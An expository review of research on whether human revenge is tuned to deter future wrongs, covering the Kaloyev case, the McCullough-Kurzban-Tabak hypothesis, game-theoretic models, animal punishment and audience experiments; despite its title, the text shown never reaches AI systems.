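# Is human vengeance calibrated to deter? The evidence, and whether AI systems learn the same pattern

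## What it means for vengeance to be calibrated for deterrence

Revenge is harm that a wronged party does to the wrongdoer in response to the wrong, either by inflicting an injury or by withholding a benefit. Avengers usually suffer too, by losing money or a friendship, or sometimes by spending years in prison. Psychologists, biologists and economists offer two main explanations of why people take revenge anyway. One is that the urge to retaliate exists because it discourages future wrongs. The other is that people simply want wrongdoers to suffer what they deserve, and any effect on future conduct is a by-product.

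The case of Vitaly Kaloyev shows how much a person can lose by taking revenge. In July 2002 two jets collided over southern Germany, in airspace managed by Swiss controllers, and 71 people died. Kaloyev, a Russian architect, lost his wife, his ten-year-old son and his four-year-old daughter, whose body he found himself, according to The Moscow Times (2012). In February 2004 he went to the Zurich home of Peter Nielsen, the only controller on duty at the time of the crash, and stabbed him to death. RFE/RL reported an allegation that he had paid a detective to find the address. A Zurich court sentenced him to eight years in prison (Swissinfo, *Kaloyev found guilty of intentional killing*, 2005). A later ruling cut the sentence to five and a quarter years, and Switzerland's highest court upheld the cut after he had served more than two-thirds of the reduced term (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Swiss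 order air controllers killer freed*, 2007). People in his native North Ossetia regarded him as a hero, and the authorities there made him a deputy minister.

Someone who explains vengeance by desert would say that Kaloyev held Nielsen responsible for the deaths and wanted him punished. On the deterrence explanation, this kind of anger spread among our ancestors because people who hit back were attacked less often, and Kaloyev inherited it whether or not he thought about the future. His testimony does little to settle the question, because he told the court that he must have killed Nielsen but could not remember doing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Traffic Controller's Killer Gets 8-Year Term* (2005).

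Deterrence seems to fit this case badly. Killing Nielsen could not teach him to act differently. He had made an error and gained nothing by it, and he was not the only one at fault. Deutsche Welle's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* reports the later conviction of managers at the air traffic company. Kaloyev had no wife or children left to protect. The killing could still have served as a deterrent through its effect on onlookers, since it did win him standing at home. But a single case cannot show whether vengeance is calibrated to deter, because nobody knows what Kaloyev would have done if he had been certain that no one would ever hear of it. The useful evidence comes from comparisons in which the wrong stays the same and the deterrent value of retaliating changes.

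### Deterrence and retribution

Deterrence means reducing future wrongs by making their consequences worse for the wrongdoer. Lawyers call it special deterrence when punishment discourages the offender from offending again, and general deterrence when it discourages other people who learn of the punishment. Retribution means punishing because the offender deserves it, whatever the effect on future conduct.

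Retaliation deters an aggressor from offending again only if he expects the victim to retaliate again. Suppose he takes something worth 2 to him and the victim retaliates by imposing a loss of 3. He ends up 1 worse off than if he had left the victim alone, but that loss is already in the past when he makes his next decision. If he puts the chance of the same retaliation at *p*, the next offence is worth 2 − 3*p* to him, so he expects to lose by it once *p* passes two-thirds. The avenger therefore has to impose a loss that the offender connects with what he did, and convince him that this victim will respond the same way next time.

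Onlookers have a harder inference to make. They must recognise that the act they are considering resembles the one that provoked the retaliation, and believe that the avenger retaliates consistently. Whether retaliation benefits the avenger overall is a separate question that depends on what he loses by retaliating and how many future wrongs he prevents.

### Why a wish for just deserts can have a deterrent function

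Deterrence and retribution are rival motives, since punishing someone to prevent the next offence is different from punishing them because this offence merits it. But the main version of the deterrence account of revenge explains why the motive for revenge exists, so it can be true of people who have never thought about deterrence.

Biologists distinguish ultimate explanations of why a behaviour exists from proximate explanations of how it works (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West 2011, *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*). The proximate motive for revenge is whatever moves the avenger at the time, such as anger or a wish for justice. The ultimate function is the past effect that led natural selection to favour that motive. Some authors extend the idea to learning, so that a habit that persisted because it was rewarded has a function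 in the same sense.

Sexual aversion between siblings is a good example of a feeling whose function explains it without being part of what people feel. *Evolutionary Psychology and Criminal Justice* (Petersen, Sell and colleagues, 2010) describes a mental system that estimates how closely related another person is from two childhood cues: whether an older child saw their mother caring for the younger one as an infant, and how long the two lived in the same home. Strong cues produce disgust at the idea of sex with that person. People feel this disgust without working out the odds of inherited disease, and telling them that contraception removes the risk does little to make the idea attractive.

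Anger at a wrongdoer could work in the same way, and there is a reason to expect it to. Once a wrong has happened, retaliation has immediate drawbacks and cannot undo the harm, so a victim who calmly weighed each case would often let it pass, and potential offenders would come to count on that. A victim who wants offenders to suffer simply because they deserve it is a more believable threat, and so might deter better than one who punishes only in order to deter.

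The distinction settles some disputes but not others. Rongjun Yu, a psychologist who wrote a commentary on the deterrence hypothesis, argued that revenge serves mainly to relieve the pain of unfair treatment. He may well be right, but this is a proximate answer that doesn't explain why hurting an offender should relieve that pain. McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, the psychologists who proposed the hypothesis, make this point in their reply to the commentators, *Putting revenge and forgiveness in an evolutionary context* (2012).

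If people saying that they care only about giving offenders what they deserve is not evidence against a deterrent function, it is not evidence for one either. A hypothesis that fits any stated motive has to be tested against other evidence that could prove it wrong.

### The hypothesis of McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak

McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak give the fullest statement of the deterrence account in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (2013). They propose that humans have an evolved "revenge system", a set of mental mechanisms that exists because it led other people to expect to gain less from exploiting whoever had it. They argue against the view, common among clinical psychologists, that revenge is a kind of disorder and forgiveness its cure.

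Older definitions describe revenge by the avenger's aim. The philosopher Jon Elster, for instance, called it an attempt, at some loss or risk to oneself, to make people suffer because they have made one suffer. McCullough and colleagues define it by its function. For them, revenge means harming a specific target, or withholding benefits from that target, in response to a harm or a withheld benefit. The behavior must also result from a cognitive system that selection shaped to deter others from treating oneself, or people in whom one has a stake, such as kin, in that way.

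Under the last clause, a driver who retaliates against a stranger on the motorway is taking revenge, even though he deters nobody, because the mechanism behind his act has the required history. A judge who sentences a thief is not taking revenge in this sense. Avoiding someone who hurt you is revenge if its purpose is to deprive him of your company, but not if its purpose is only to keep you out of his reach.

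This is a reasonable way for biologists to define revenge, and they define "signal" and "cooperation" similarly. But if harm counts as revenge only when a deterrent mechanism produced it, then "revenge evolved to deter" is true by definition, and we still have to ask whether people's actual retaliation is revenge at all. The plain definition, harm in response to a wrong, avoids this problem because it doesn't assume what revenge is for.

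The core of the hypothesis is a claim about what revenge changes in the offender's mind. The authors borrow the idea of a welfare tradeoff ratio, which expresses how much weight one person gives to another's welfare relative to his own:

- At a ratio of 1, he would impose a cost of 1 on the other person only if he gained at least 1 by it.
- At one half, he would impose a cost of up to 2 for the same gain.
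- At zero, he would impose any cost for any gain, however small.
- Below zero, he would pay to do harm.

An offence is evidence of how much weight the offender gives your welfare relative to his own. Someone who does you a large injury for a small gain has shown that he gives it little weight. The hypothesis is that revenge evolved because it raised this ratio.

Revenge works by making the offender more cautious, not fonder of the avenger. Petersen and colleagues distinguish an intrinsic ratio, which governs how someone treats you when you will never find out, from a monitored ratio, which governs how he treats you when you or your allies might. An employee who fears a colleague may be careful around him in the office but criticize him in private, in which case the employee's monitored ratio is high and his intrinsic ratio is low. Revenge raises the monitored ratio. McCullough and colleagues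 argue that forgiveness serves to raise the intrinsic ratio, and that it holds revenge back when the relationship is worth more than the deterrence.

In this scheme, anger is the proximate motive that leads from harm to retaliation. Petersen and colleagues describe its goal as making the target give the angry person's welfare more weight, where "goal" means a product of evolution and not a conscious intention. An injury should provoke more anger when the offender gained little from it, because that implies he gives the victim's welfare less weight relative to his own. An accident should provoke less anger than an intended harm of the same size, because it shows nothing about how the offender values the victim. Kaloyev's revenge is therefore hard to explain unless he thought the controller had disregarded the passengers' lives rather than just made a mistake.

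### What "calibrated" commits the hypothesis to

Vengeance is calibrated for deterrence if, for the same wrong, people retaliate more where retaliation would deter more and less where it would deter less. This is a stronger claim than saying that vengeance has a deterrent function. Selection could have produced an anger that responds to every wrong with the same force, regardless of who is watching or what comes next, and such an anger might still have deterred enough wrongs on average to survive. The claim of calibration is also about averages. Pat Barclay, another commentator on the 2013 article, pointed out that people misjudge costs, risks and intentions, so even a well-tuned system would produce some wildly excessive revenge and some excessive forgiveness.

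McCullough and colleagues describe a limiting case in which a valued partner wrongs you in complete privacy, then convinces you that he never will, or never could, do it again. Revenge would deter nothing, so they expect the urge for it to weaken. Researchers have varied the cues that this case removes, such as witnesses and the risk of a repeat offense.

An audience matters for general deterrence because retaliation can deter only the offender if nobody else learns of the wrong or the response. Someone who only wants the offender to get what they deserve has no reason to punish more harshly in front of others, since the offender deserves the same punishment either way.

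Future interaction matters because an offender who will never meet the victim again cannot repeat the offence against him. The weight that expected later encounters have in a present choice is called "the shadow of the future". A long shared future makes deterring the offender more valuable, but it also gives him more chances to strike back and often means that the relationship is worth preserving. McCullough and colleagues therefore expect a longer future to favour revenge only when the value of the relationship is held constant.

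Acknowledgment is a sign from the offender that he understands why he was punished, with or without an apology or a promise to reform. It matters because, in the arithmetic above, an offender who blames his loss on bad luck doesn't change his expectations. If deterrence shaped the appetite for revenge, people should therefore find revenge more satisfying when the offender visibly connects the punishment to what he did. This cue distinguishes deterrence from retribution less well than the others do, because many retributivists also think an offender should understand his punishment as deserved.

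McCullough and colleagues stop short of the strongest form of calibration, stating that revenge need not disappear when people have no chance of meeting again, because our psychology may date from a world in which they usually did. Gintis (2012), in *An implausible model and evolutionary explanation of the revenge motive*, finds this explanation implausible. Because McCullough and colleagues allow for such cases, revenge between strangers cannot by itself refute their hypothesis. Evidence that retaliation does not vary with the cues at all would be much more damaging.

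Sensitivity to the cues would be evidence that retaliation tracks deterrent value, but weaker evidence about how people came to retaliate that way. Three other commentators, Holbrook, Fessler and Gervais, suggested that anger and general abilities, such as foresight and concern for reputation, could do everything the supposed revenge system does. McCullough and colleagues answer that this doesn't explain why harm makes people angry and not, say, cheerful. That seems right, but a person who retaliates more in public may still be reasoning about his reputation on the spot.

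### The games

Much of the evidence comes from games that volunteers play for money. Revenge in these games is usually costly punishment, in which the punisher gives up something of their own. The encounters are often anonymous and one-shot, meaning the players do not know each other's identity and will not meet again. The dollar amounts below are illustrative, since stakes vary between studies.

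In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10 between himself and a responder. If the responder accepts, both receive the proposed shares, and if she refuses, both get nothing. Turning down an offer of $2 therefore costs her $2 and costs the proposer $8.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, he earns $5 and the other earns nothing. When the same pair plays repeatedly, a player can respond to a defection by defecting in the next round. This is not always revenge, because defecting also protects him from a second loss.

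In the public goods game, four players receive $20 each and decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. If all four contribute everything, each ends with $32, but a player who keeps his $20 while the others contribute theirs ends with $44 and leaves them with $24 each. In the version with punishment, players then see what the others contributed and can pay, for example, $1 to reduce another player's earnings by $3.

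In the third-party punishment game, one player divides $10 with a second player, who has no say. A third player, who has $5 and is not affected by the division, sees it and may spend $1 to take $3 from the divider. Because the wrong did not harm the punisher, third-party punishment isn't revenge by the plain definition, and a motive to protect oneself explains it less directly than it explains revenge.

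## Models of when retaliation pays

Biologists and economists build mathematical models to work out when retaliation prevents enough harm to outweigh what the avenger loses by retaliating. One inequality, with invented numbers, illustrates the basic logic.

### A simple condition

Suppose the offender will have, on average, *n* more chances to harm the same victim, and will take each one with some probability if she does not retaliate. If she retaliates and he understands why, that probability drops by *d*, which prevents *n*·*d* wrongs on average. If *a* is the chance that he understands and *h* is the harm each wrong would do her, the expected deterrent value of retaliating is *a*·*n*·*d*·*h*.

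Other people may learn of the retaliation too. If there are *k* onlookers, each with *m* chances to harm her, and the likelihood that any of them takes such a chance drops by *e*, then deterring them is worth *k*·*m*·*e*·*h*. Retaliation that costs her *c* pays if

*a*·*n*·*d*·*h* + *k*·*m*·*e*·*h* > *c*

Suppose the harm is 3 and the cost of retaliating is 1. The offender is certain to understand (*a* = 1), but the two will probably not meet again (*n* = 0.3), and retaliation lowers the likelihood of a repeat by 50 percentage points (*d* = 0.5), for example from 80 percent to 30. Deterring him is then worth 3 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is less than the cost, so the victim loses by retaliating if nobody is watching. Each onlooker has a 10 percent chance of getting an opportunity to harm her (*m* = 0.1), and seeing her retaliate makes them 10 percentage points less likely to take it (*e*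 = 0.1), which adds 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.03. With ten onlookers the total is 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75, still less than the cost, but with twenty it is 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05, which exceeds it.

If the offender has no idea why he was hit, *a* is zero and so is the first term. The benefit with twenty onlookers is then only 0.60, and the victim would need 34 for retaliation to be worthwhile. The second term doesn't contain *a* because onlookers may understand why the offender was hit even if he doesn't.

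The drops *d* and *e* measure the difference between retaliating and doing nothing. A victim with no reputation may gain a lot from one act of revenge, while someone everybody already fears may gain little, unless people would see a single failure to retaliate as weakness. The inequality also leaves out any harm that the offender would have done to other people. If a victim's revenge stops a thief from robbing strangers, the strangers benefit but she alone bears the burden. The inequality compares retaliation only with doing nothing, although a victim could also demand an apology or avoid the offender. Petersen and colleagues expect evolution to have produced several such responses to exploitation, since punishing is burdensome and often impractical.

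### Counter-attacks and lost relationships

The offender may hit back. If he does so with probability *r* and the counter-attack lowers the victim's payoff by *s*, we subtract *r*·*s* from the left-hand side. With twenty onlookers the victim gained only 0.05, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 1 to a counter-attack would turn her gain into a loss.

She may also lose the benefits the offender would have brought her, which is the loss that McCullough and colleagues think forgiveness evolved to prevent. Suppose that for every chance he has to harm her, he would also have brought her benefits worth *g*, and that retaliation makes him withdraw them with probability *l*. The expected loss is then *l*·*n*·*g*. Both this loss and the value of deterring him grow with the number of chances he has, so each further chance adds *a*·*d*·*h* − *l*·*g* to the net benefit of retaliating.

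With the numbers above, *a*·*d*·*h* is 1.5. Suppose the probability of losing the benefits is one half. If the benefits are worth 2 each time, every further chance adds 0.5 in favour of revenge, so revenge is worthwhile if the future is long enough, even with nobody watching. If they are worth 4, every further chance subtracts 0.5, so revenge becomes less worthwhile the longer the two expect to know each other.

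Petersen and colleagues' theory predicts that people choose between punishing an offender and making peace with him based on cues to how valuable he is likely to be in future, after allowing for the offences he is likely to commit. So a study in which people go easier on offenders they will meet again does not by itself refute the deterrence account.

An account that can use the value of the relationship to explain both more revenge and less revenge explains nothing unless researchers measure that value separately or fix it in advance.

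### Punishment in animals

The first term of the inequality is close to the idea of punishment that the biologists Clutton-Brock and Parker proposed in 1995. Other biologists had written much more about animals returning favours than about animals returning injuries. Clutton-Brock and Parker argued that retaliation is common in social animals, which use it to maintain dominance, discourage cheats and parasites, discipline offspring and keep others cooperating.

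The review *Punishment* defines punishment as a sequence of steps. One animal cheats, lowering its partner's payoff. The partner then accepts a temporary loss to lower the cheat's payoff. Afterwards the cheat cooperates more with the punisher, whose payoff rises as a result. The payoffs are survival and reproduction. Some biologists also count responses that involve no loss for the punisher, such as withholding a benefit. These are easy to explain, because *c*, the punisher's loss, is zero and any deterrence is a gain.

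Clutton-Brock and Parker's game-theory analysis included the risk that the target retaliates, according to *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice*. That risk suggests that dominant animals should be the ones to punish, since they have little to fear from subordinates (a low *r* in the inequality). They also have more to gain (a high *h*). *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* points out that dominant animals control the group's food and have priority in breeding, so they profit most when others cooperate, and that most animal punishers are dominant.

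This definition of "punishment" includes the later gain, so an attack counts only if the target changes its behaviour afterwards. Biologists have seldom shown that this happens. Some prefer to call many of the supposed cases harassment, because the target gives way at once but may behave no differently later. Female house mice that nurse their young together did not punish partners who left the work to them, at least over periods of 4 or 12 hours.

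Cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat parasites off larger "client" fish, are a better example. When a female cheats a client that she and a male are serving together, the male may punish her. She then cooperates more, and he is less likely to lose the client. *When Punishment Pays* generalises from cases like this. In its model, individuals meet repeatedly and can switch to cooperating after being punished. Punishment spreads even when it starts out rare, if the punisher's own share of the benefit is more than it loses by punishing. This holds even when other group members benefit too.

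Researchers disagree about whether people respond to punishment in this way. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* states that in experiments the target seldom becomes more cooperative towards the punisher. Other researchers see more support for this response in the experiments. If *d* is small among humans, most of the value of revenge would have to come from its effect on people who hear about it.

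It is also hard to judge the value of deterrence by counting acts of retaliation, because a threat that works perfectly never has to be carried out. Cant (2010), in *The role of threats in animal cooperation*, notes that threats of punishment shape human behaviour although people rarely need to act on them. Hidden threats seem to work in some animal societies as well, though not in others.

### Punishment through reputation

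Earlier models had mostly found that punishers do worse than people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others. In *The evolution of punishment through reputation* (2011), Miguel dos Santos, Daniel Rankin and Claus Wedekind added the assumption that punishing affects a player's reputation, and that others consider this reputation when deciding whether to help her. A player loses something when she punishes someone who refused to help. But later partners know that she punishes refusals, so they help her more often, and over enough encounters she can gain more from the extra help than she lost by punishing.

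They first showed this analytically. Then they ran computer simulations with up to 40 more complicated strategies, including some that responded to a reputation for generosity and some that punished people who had cooperated. Punishment could still evolve because the punisher herself regained what she lost by punishing, so the explanation did not depend on any benefit to the group.

Hilbe and Traulsen (2012), in *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders*, name two limits of earlier analytical models. Players could not punish cooperators, and they could respond only to another player's last action. Hilbe and Traulsen's model removes the first restriction and lets reputations rest on more than one action. A coin toss makes one player the donor and the other the recipient. In their main example, the donor can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the recipient 4, and the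 recipient can then give up 1 to make the donor lose 3. Each recipient punishes only donors who refuse to help, only donors who help, all donors or none. Some donors always help and some never do. The rest are opportunists, who help a recipient if they know that she punishes only those who refuse. A donor knows how a recipient punishes with probability λ, through experience, observation or gossip.

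Suppose a recipient meets opportunists who refuse to help anyone they know nothing about. If she never punishes, she never gets help and earns nothing. If she punishes every refusal, she gains 4 when the donor knows about her, which happens with probability λ, and loses 1 when he does not. On average she earns 4λ − (1 − λ), which is positive once λ exceeds one-fifth. For large populations, Hilbe and Traulsen find that the general threshold is the cost of punishing divided by the sum of that cost and the benefit of being helped. The size of the fine hardly matters, as long as it is more than the donor saves by refusing.

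They then simulated 80 players who tended to copy whoever was doing better. When encounters were completely anonymous, neither help nor the punishment of refusals became common. Above the threshold, recipients began punishing refusals almost at once and donors began to help, even when nobody in the starting population did either. Punishment of refusals also remained common when every target hit back, so that punishers lost as much as their targets. On the same formula, a loss of 3 for the punisher raises the threshold from one-fifth to three-sevenths, or about 43 percent.

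In games with more than two players, the threshold rises with the size of the group. In the earlier illustration, by contrast, revenge was worthwhile with twenty onlookers but not with ten. The difference is probably that the extra onlookers watched a single act of revenge and added nothing to the avenger's burden, whereas each extra member of a public goods group is another person she may have to punish.

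Gossip can be inaccurate, and finding out how someone responded to a wrong may take effort. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* presents a model in which retaliation can evolve as a deterrent even though observing recent retaliation lowers the observer's payoff. The result also holds in a simplified ultimatum game, where responders who always reject unfair offers become known as tough bargainers and fair offers prevail in the long run.

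A reputation for punishing could also attract help simply because people like punishers and want to reward them. *Human cooperation based on punishment reputation* (dos Santos, Rankin and Wedekind, 2013) reports an experimental test of the reputation model that separated the two possibilities. In the experiment, 163 students played in groups of seven to nine. A donor could pay 1 Swiss franc to give a receiver 2, and the receiver could pay 1 to make the donor lose 2. A screen showed each receiver's punishment score, which went up when she punished a refusal and down when she left one unpunished. The screen did not identify the donors, so nobody could build a reputation for generosity.

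After eight of the sixteen rounds, the experimenters changed the rules for some groups. When they abolished punishment but left the old scores on the screen, donors no longer favoured receivers with high scores. Receivers punished less when punishment was still allowed but the scores were hidden. Helping declined in both cases. The students seem to have feared punishers more than they admired them, as the deterrence account predicts. But only 36 students in four groups continued without punishment, too few to rule out a mild liking for punishers. The students also couldn't choose their partners, and being liked would matter most if they could.

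In the groups that played all sixteen rounds under the original rules, the extra help covered the cost of punishing on average, but results varied widely. The correlation between a player's punishment score and net gain ranged from −0.80 in one group to 0.78 in another, and punishers did best where donors took the scores into account. Punishing was therefore risky even when reputations were public, because the return depended on how other people responded.

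### What the rival accounts predict

A model can show what could evolve under its assumptions, but it can't establish what actually evolved. Hilbe and Traulsen's results make it credible that selection or learning favoured retaliation because it deters, but retaliation might have spread for another reason. To find out, researchers need cases where the competing explanations predict different behaviour.

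Retribution is the main alternative to deterrence as an explanation for punishment. A purely retributive punisher wants only to make the offender suffer, so *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* predicts that punishment should satisfy her equally whatever other effect it has on him. Signalling is another explanation. A person who punishes wrongdoers may show potential partners that she is trustworthy, and benefit when they choose her, whether or not anyone fears her. A third explanation is envy, the wish not to have less than someone else. Hilbe and Traulsen find that spite, meaning harm done to everyone regardless of conduct, can become established when encounters are anonymous, groups are small and punishers sacrifice little, because being ahead of a few rivals then matters more than one's absolute payoff. Many laboratory experiments have all of these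 features, so they may exaggerate how spiteful people are elsewhere.

Retribution and envy predict much the same response to an audience, the prospect of future interaction, and acknowledgment, so telling them apart takes a different test. If a player pays $1 to take $1 from an offender, the gap between them stays the same, so retribution gives a reason to do it but envy does not. Envy, unlike retribution, also gives a reason to harm someone who got ahead without wronging anyone.

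In the table, "future" means expected encounters with the offender, with the value of the relationship held constant.

| Account | Others are watching | Longer future with the offender | Offender shows that he understands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterrence | More retaliation (same as signalling) | More retaliation (differs from the other accounts in most cases) | More satisfaction (same as retribution, if desert requires understanding) |
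| Pure retribution | No change (same as envy) | No change (same as envy) | No change if only suffering counts (same as envy); more satisfaction if he must understand that he deserved it (same as deterrence) |
| Signalling to possible partners | More retaliation (same as deterrence), above all if onlookers can choose partners | No change (same as retribution and envy), unless the offender is himself a possible partner | No change (same as envy), unless onlookers see it and think better of the punisher |
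| Envy | No change (same as retribution) | No change (same as retribution) | No change, since the offender has as much as before (same as retribution, if only suffering counts) |

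## Experiments that let others watch

Experimenters can easily vary how many people will find out about a punishment while keeping the wrong and the cost of punishing the same. Deterrence and signalling both predict more punishment in front of others. Knowing who the onlookers are and what they could later do to the punisher helps distinguish the two explanations.

### Victims in front of an audience

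*The effects of need to maintain face on interpersonal bargaining* (Brown, 1968) describes an early experiment of this kind. An accomplice exploited each volunteer in a bargaining game. An audience then told some volunteers that they had looked foolish and weak, and told others, who had been exploited in the same way, that they had looked good. The humiliated volunteers were more likely to retaliate and did so more severely, even though they had to give up some of their own gains to do it.

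Brown gave both groups an audience and varied what the onlookers thought of the victim. This makes his result more relevant to deterrence than a finding that people retaliate more when watched. A victim whom others consider weak can expect more trouble from them, so he gains more by correcting that impression. A victim who only wanted to look trustworthy would have less reason to hit back, since nobody had questioned his honesty. But the motive could also be retribution. By making the volunteer look foolish in public, the exploiter had injured him a second time, and a worse offence deserves a worse punishment. Separating these explanations would require a condition in which victims feel humiliated but know that no onlooker thinks less of them.

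Offenders can also feel a need to save face. People who feel it strongly are much less likely to give way to a deterrent threat, and may take the threat as a personal attack. Retaliating in public could therefore impress the onlookers but make the offender harder to deter and more likely to hit back. In the earlier inequality, an audience raises *k*, but it may also lower *d* and raise *r*, so even a perfectly calibrated avenger would not always retaliate more in public.

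Kim, Smith and Brigham (1998) studied how victims respond when one party has more power than the other and when third parties know of the harm. McCullough and colleagues cite this work and Brown's as evidence that victims retaliate more when others have witnessed the provocation, especially if the victim knows that the audience saw how unjust it was. Felson's study of street disputes is consistent with this. The effect of injustice is hard to interpret because it has two possible explanations. Letting an outrageous wrong pass in public may make the victim look especially easy to exploit, as the deterrence account holds, but onlookers who have seen an outrage are also less likely to disapprove of the revenge.

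The economists Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick (1995) found hardly any audience effect among victims. They used a small variant of the ultimatum game, which Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien describe in *Audience effects on moralistic punishment* (2007). The proposer offered either an even split of $4 or an unequal one, such as $3.40 for himself and 60 cents for the responder. The responder could accept the offer or leave both players with nothing, so rejecting that unequal split meant giving up 60 cents to take $3.40 from the proposer. In one condition, the experimenters could not find out what any responder had chosen. Responders punished unequal splits about as much as in the control condition, and Bolton and Zwick concluded that being observed by an experimenter mattered little compared with people's readiness to punish unfair treatment.

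This is good evidence that victims will punish when no outsider is watching. It is weaker evidence against deterrence, because Bolton and Zwick removed only the experimenter as an observer, and the experimenter was never going to play against the responder. The proposer still learned that his offer had failed, so the refusal could still have taught him a lesson. A retributivist would predict the same behaviour. The sums were also tiny.

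The 2013 experiment by dos Santos, Rankin and Wedekind is a better test, because its onlookers would later decide whether to help the punisher. Players punished less when nobody could see their punishment scores, and high scores stopped attracting help once punishment was impossible. These punishers were avenging wrongs against themselves, so this is the most direct laboratory evidence that an audience affects revenge through its deterrent value. The experiment shows that people can calibrate revenge to an audience, but they may not have arrived doing so. The students had already played eight rounds when the rules changed, and may have learned during the session that punishing benefits them when others can see it.

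### Third parties in front of an audience

Most laboratory work on audiences concerns people whom the wrong did not harm. *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004), by the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, is the standard comparison and used one-shot games. In one game, a player could transfer up to 100 points to another, and a third player with 50 points could spend some to punish the first, with each point spent removing 3. Of the 22 third players, 14 were willing to punish. When the first player transferred nothing, average spending on punishment was 14 points, which took 42 from him. He still ended with 58 points, more than the 50 he would have kept after an equal split. In a prisoner's dilemma, 11 of 24 third players punished someone who had defected against a cooperator, and average spending was only 3.35 points, about 8 percent of what they had.

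Alongside their own work, Kurzban and colleagues review other experiments that found even less punishment. In one, 15 percent of participants punished an unfair player, which was not significantly different from the share who punished a fair one. In another, 10 percent paid to punish members of a group they did not belong to, and the average amount was about 10 cents when people were earning about $16.

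Kurzban and colleagues then asked how much of this punishment depends on someone finding out. Their first experiment began with 14 students playing a trust game in the morning. One of these students had trusted another, who could have taken $20 and left her with $20 but instead took $39 and left her with $1. In the afternoon, 43 different students received $7 each and a photocopy of that decision. Every dollar they gave up would reduce the untrustworthy player's earnings by $3. (The experimenters averaged the deductions, so he did not lose the full amount many times over.)

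In the anonymous condition, students sealed the money for deductions in an envelope and dropped it into an opaque bin on the way out, so that nobody could tell who had given what. In the other condition, they counted out the money in front of an experimenter. Nine of 24 students punished in the anonymous condition, and 9 of 19 did so in front of the experimenter. The difference in the amounts they spent narrowly missed statistical significance, even on a one-tailed test (p = 0.06). Kurzban and colleagues then compared how many students had given up more than half of their money. That difference was significant (p = 0.002), and remained so after a correction for the other cutoffs they could have chosen. But they ran this analysis only after the first one fell short, so the experiment would be weak evidence on its own.

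The second experiment was larger, and the wrong being punished was less ambiguous. Two people had played a prisoner's dilemma in which they moved in turn. The first had cooperated and the second had then defected, taking $30 and leaving the first with nothing when each could have had $25. Eighty-seven new students each received $10, which they could keep or spend to reduce the defector's payoff, again by $3 for every $1 spent. In a third condition, students knew that after sealing their envelopes they would stand up, one at a time, and tell a room of about 15 people how much they had spent.

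| Who would learn what a student spent | Students | Share who punished | Average spent | Average loss to the defector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 31 | 42% | $1.06 | $3.18 |
| The experimenter | 26 | 65% | $2.54 | $7.62 |
| The experimenters and the other students | 30 | 67% | $3.17 | $9.51 |

The averages and standard deviations imply an effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation for the experimenter and about three-quarters for the full audience, both fairly large for social psychology. An audience made more students punish and made the punishers harsher. Those who punished spent about $2.50 on average when nobody would know and about $4.75 when the whole room would know.

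The last column matters for deterrence because the defector had gained $5 by defecting. The anonymous students left him with a profit, while the students in the other two conditions made him worse off than if he had cooperated. Only the observed punishment was large enough to discourage someone who expected the same punishment again.

However, the punishers had little reason to deter these observers. The experimenter was never going to take a student's money in a game, and the students probably did not expect to meet one another again. Audience size also seemed to matter little. If punishment is useful because it deters onlookers, it should be more useful when there are more of them, yet adding more than a dozen people raised the average by only 63 cents, well within chance. The sample is too small to draw much from this, since the standard error of that difference is about 84 cents and the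 true effect could be $2 or more. A defender of the deterrence account can reply that people respond to being watched by anyone, because our ancestors were usually watched by people they would have to deal with again. But someone who thinks that punishers want to look good can make the same argument.

In their written comments on their decisions, none of the students mentioned being watched as a reason for punishing. Independent raters, scoring the comments from 1 to 7, found slightly more anger in those of students who had an observer (about 2.4, against 1.9 under anonymity). Kurzban and colleagues suggest that observation may make people angrier and less likely to calculate their own interest, though they warn against relying on such small differences. If they are right, an audience could make people punish more without making them think about their reputation at all. Students who had just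 spent $5 on punishing a stranger may also have written comments that would justify it. At least one student in the public condition was certainly thinking about how they looked, because they tried to deceive the room by announcing a false result.

It seems unlikely that the students produced the result on purpose to please the experimenters. Each student saw only one condition, so they would have had to guess what the other conditions were and how people in them behaved. A student may well have wanted the experimenter to think she was suitably strict, but then she was responding to an audience, which is the effect Kurzban and colleagues were looking for.

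In their design, anyone who learned what a person spent also learned who that person was. Jared Piazza and Jesse Bering separated the two in *The effects of perceived anonymity on altruistic punishment* (2008). One group of participants knew that another player would learn their decision but not their name, a second group knew that the player would learn both, and a control group decided in complete privacy. Both of the first two groups punished more than the control group. This is hard to reconcile with a finely tuned concern for reputation of any kind, since a punisher whom nobody can identify becomes neither feared nor trusted. It fits better with a crude response to the thought that somebody knows.

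### What kind of reputation punishers want

Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2016) gave the fullest statement of the main alternative to deterrence in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*. Suppose some people gain more than others from treating their partners well, perhaps because they expect longer relationships or because others reward them for it. If the same circumstances also make punishing wrongdoers less of a burden for them, punishing is a believable sign that a person belongs to this group. Potential partners should then choose people who punish, and the benefits of being chosen can outweigh the burden of punishing even if it deters no one.

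In the experiments, one player first had the chance to punish someone for being selfish towards a stranger. Another player then decided how much money to entrust to the first player. Players trusted punishers more, and punishers did return more of the money. The model also predicts that punishing loses much of its value as a signal when people have a better way to show that they are trustworthy, such as helping someone directly. As predicted, when players could also help, others took their punishing as weaker evidence of trustworthiness, and they punished less.

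*Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation* reports 24 studies, with 21,296 participants, that compared people who punish a perpetrator with people who compensate the victim. Compensating improved a person's reputation more and made others more willing to choose that person as a partner. Even participants who preferred to punish wanted a partner who compensates. So if third parties punish to attract partners, they are choosing the less effective method, unless the experimenter gives them no other option. The experiments in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* count more directly against the signalling account.

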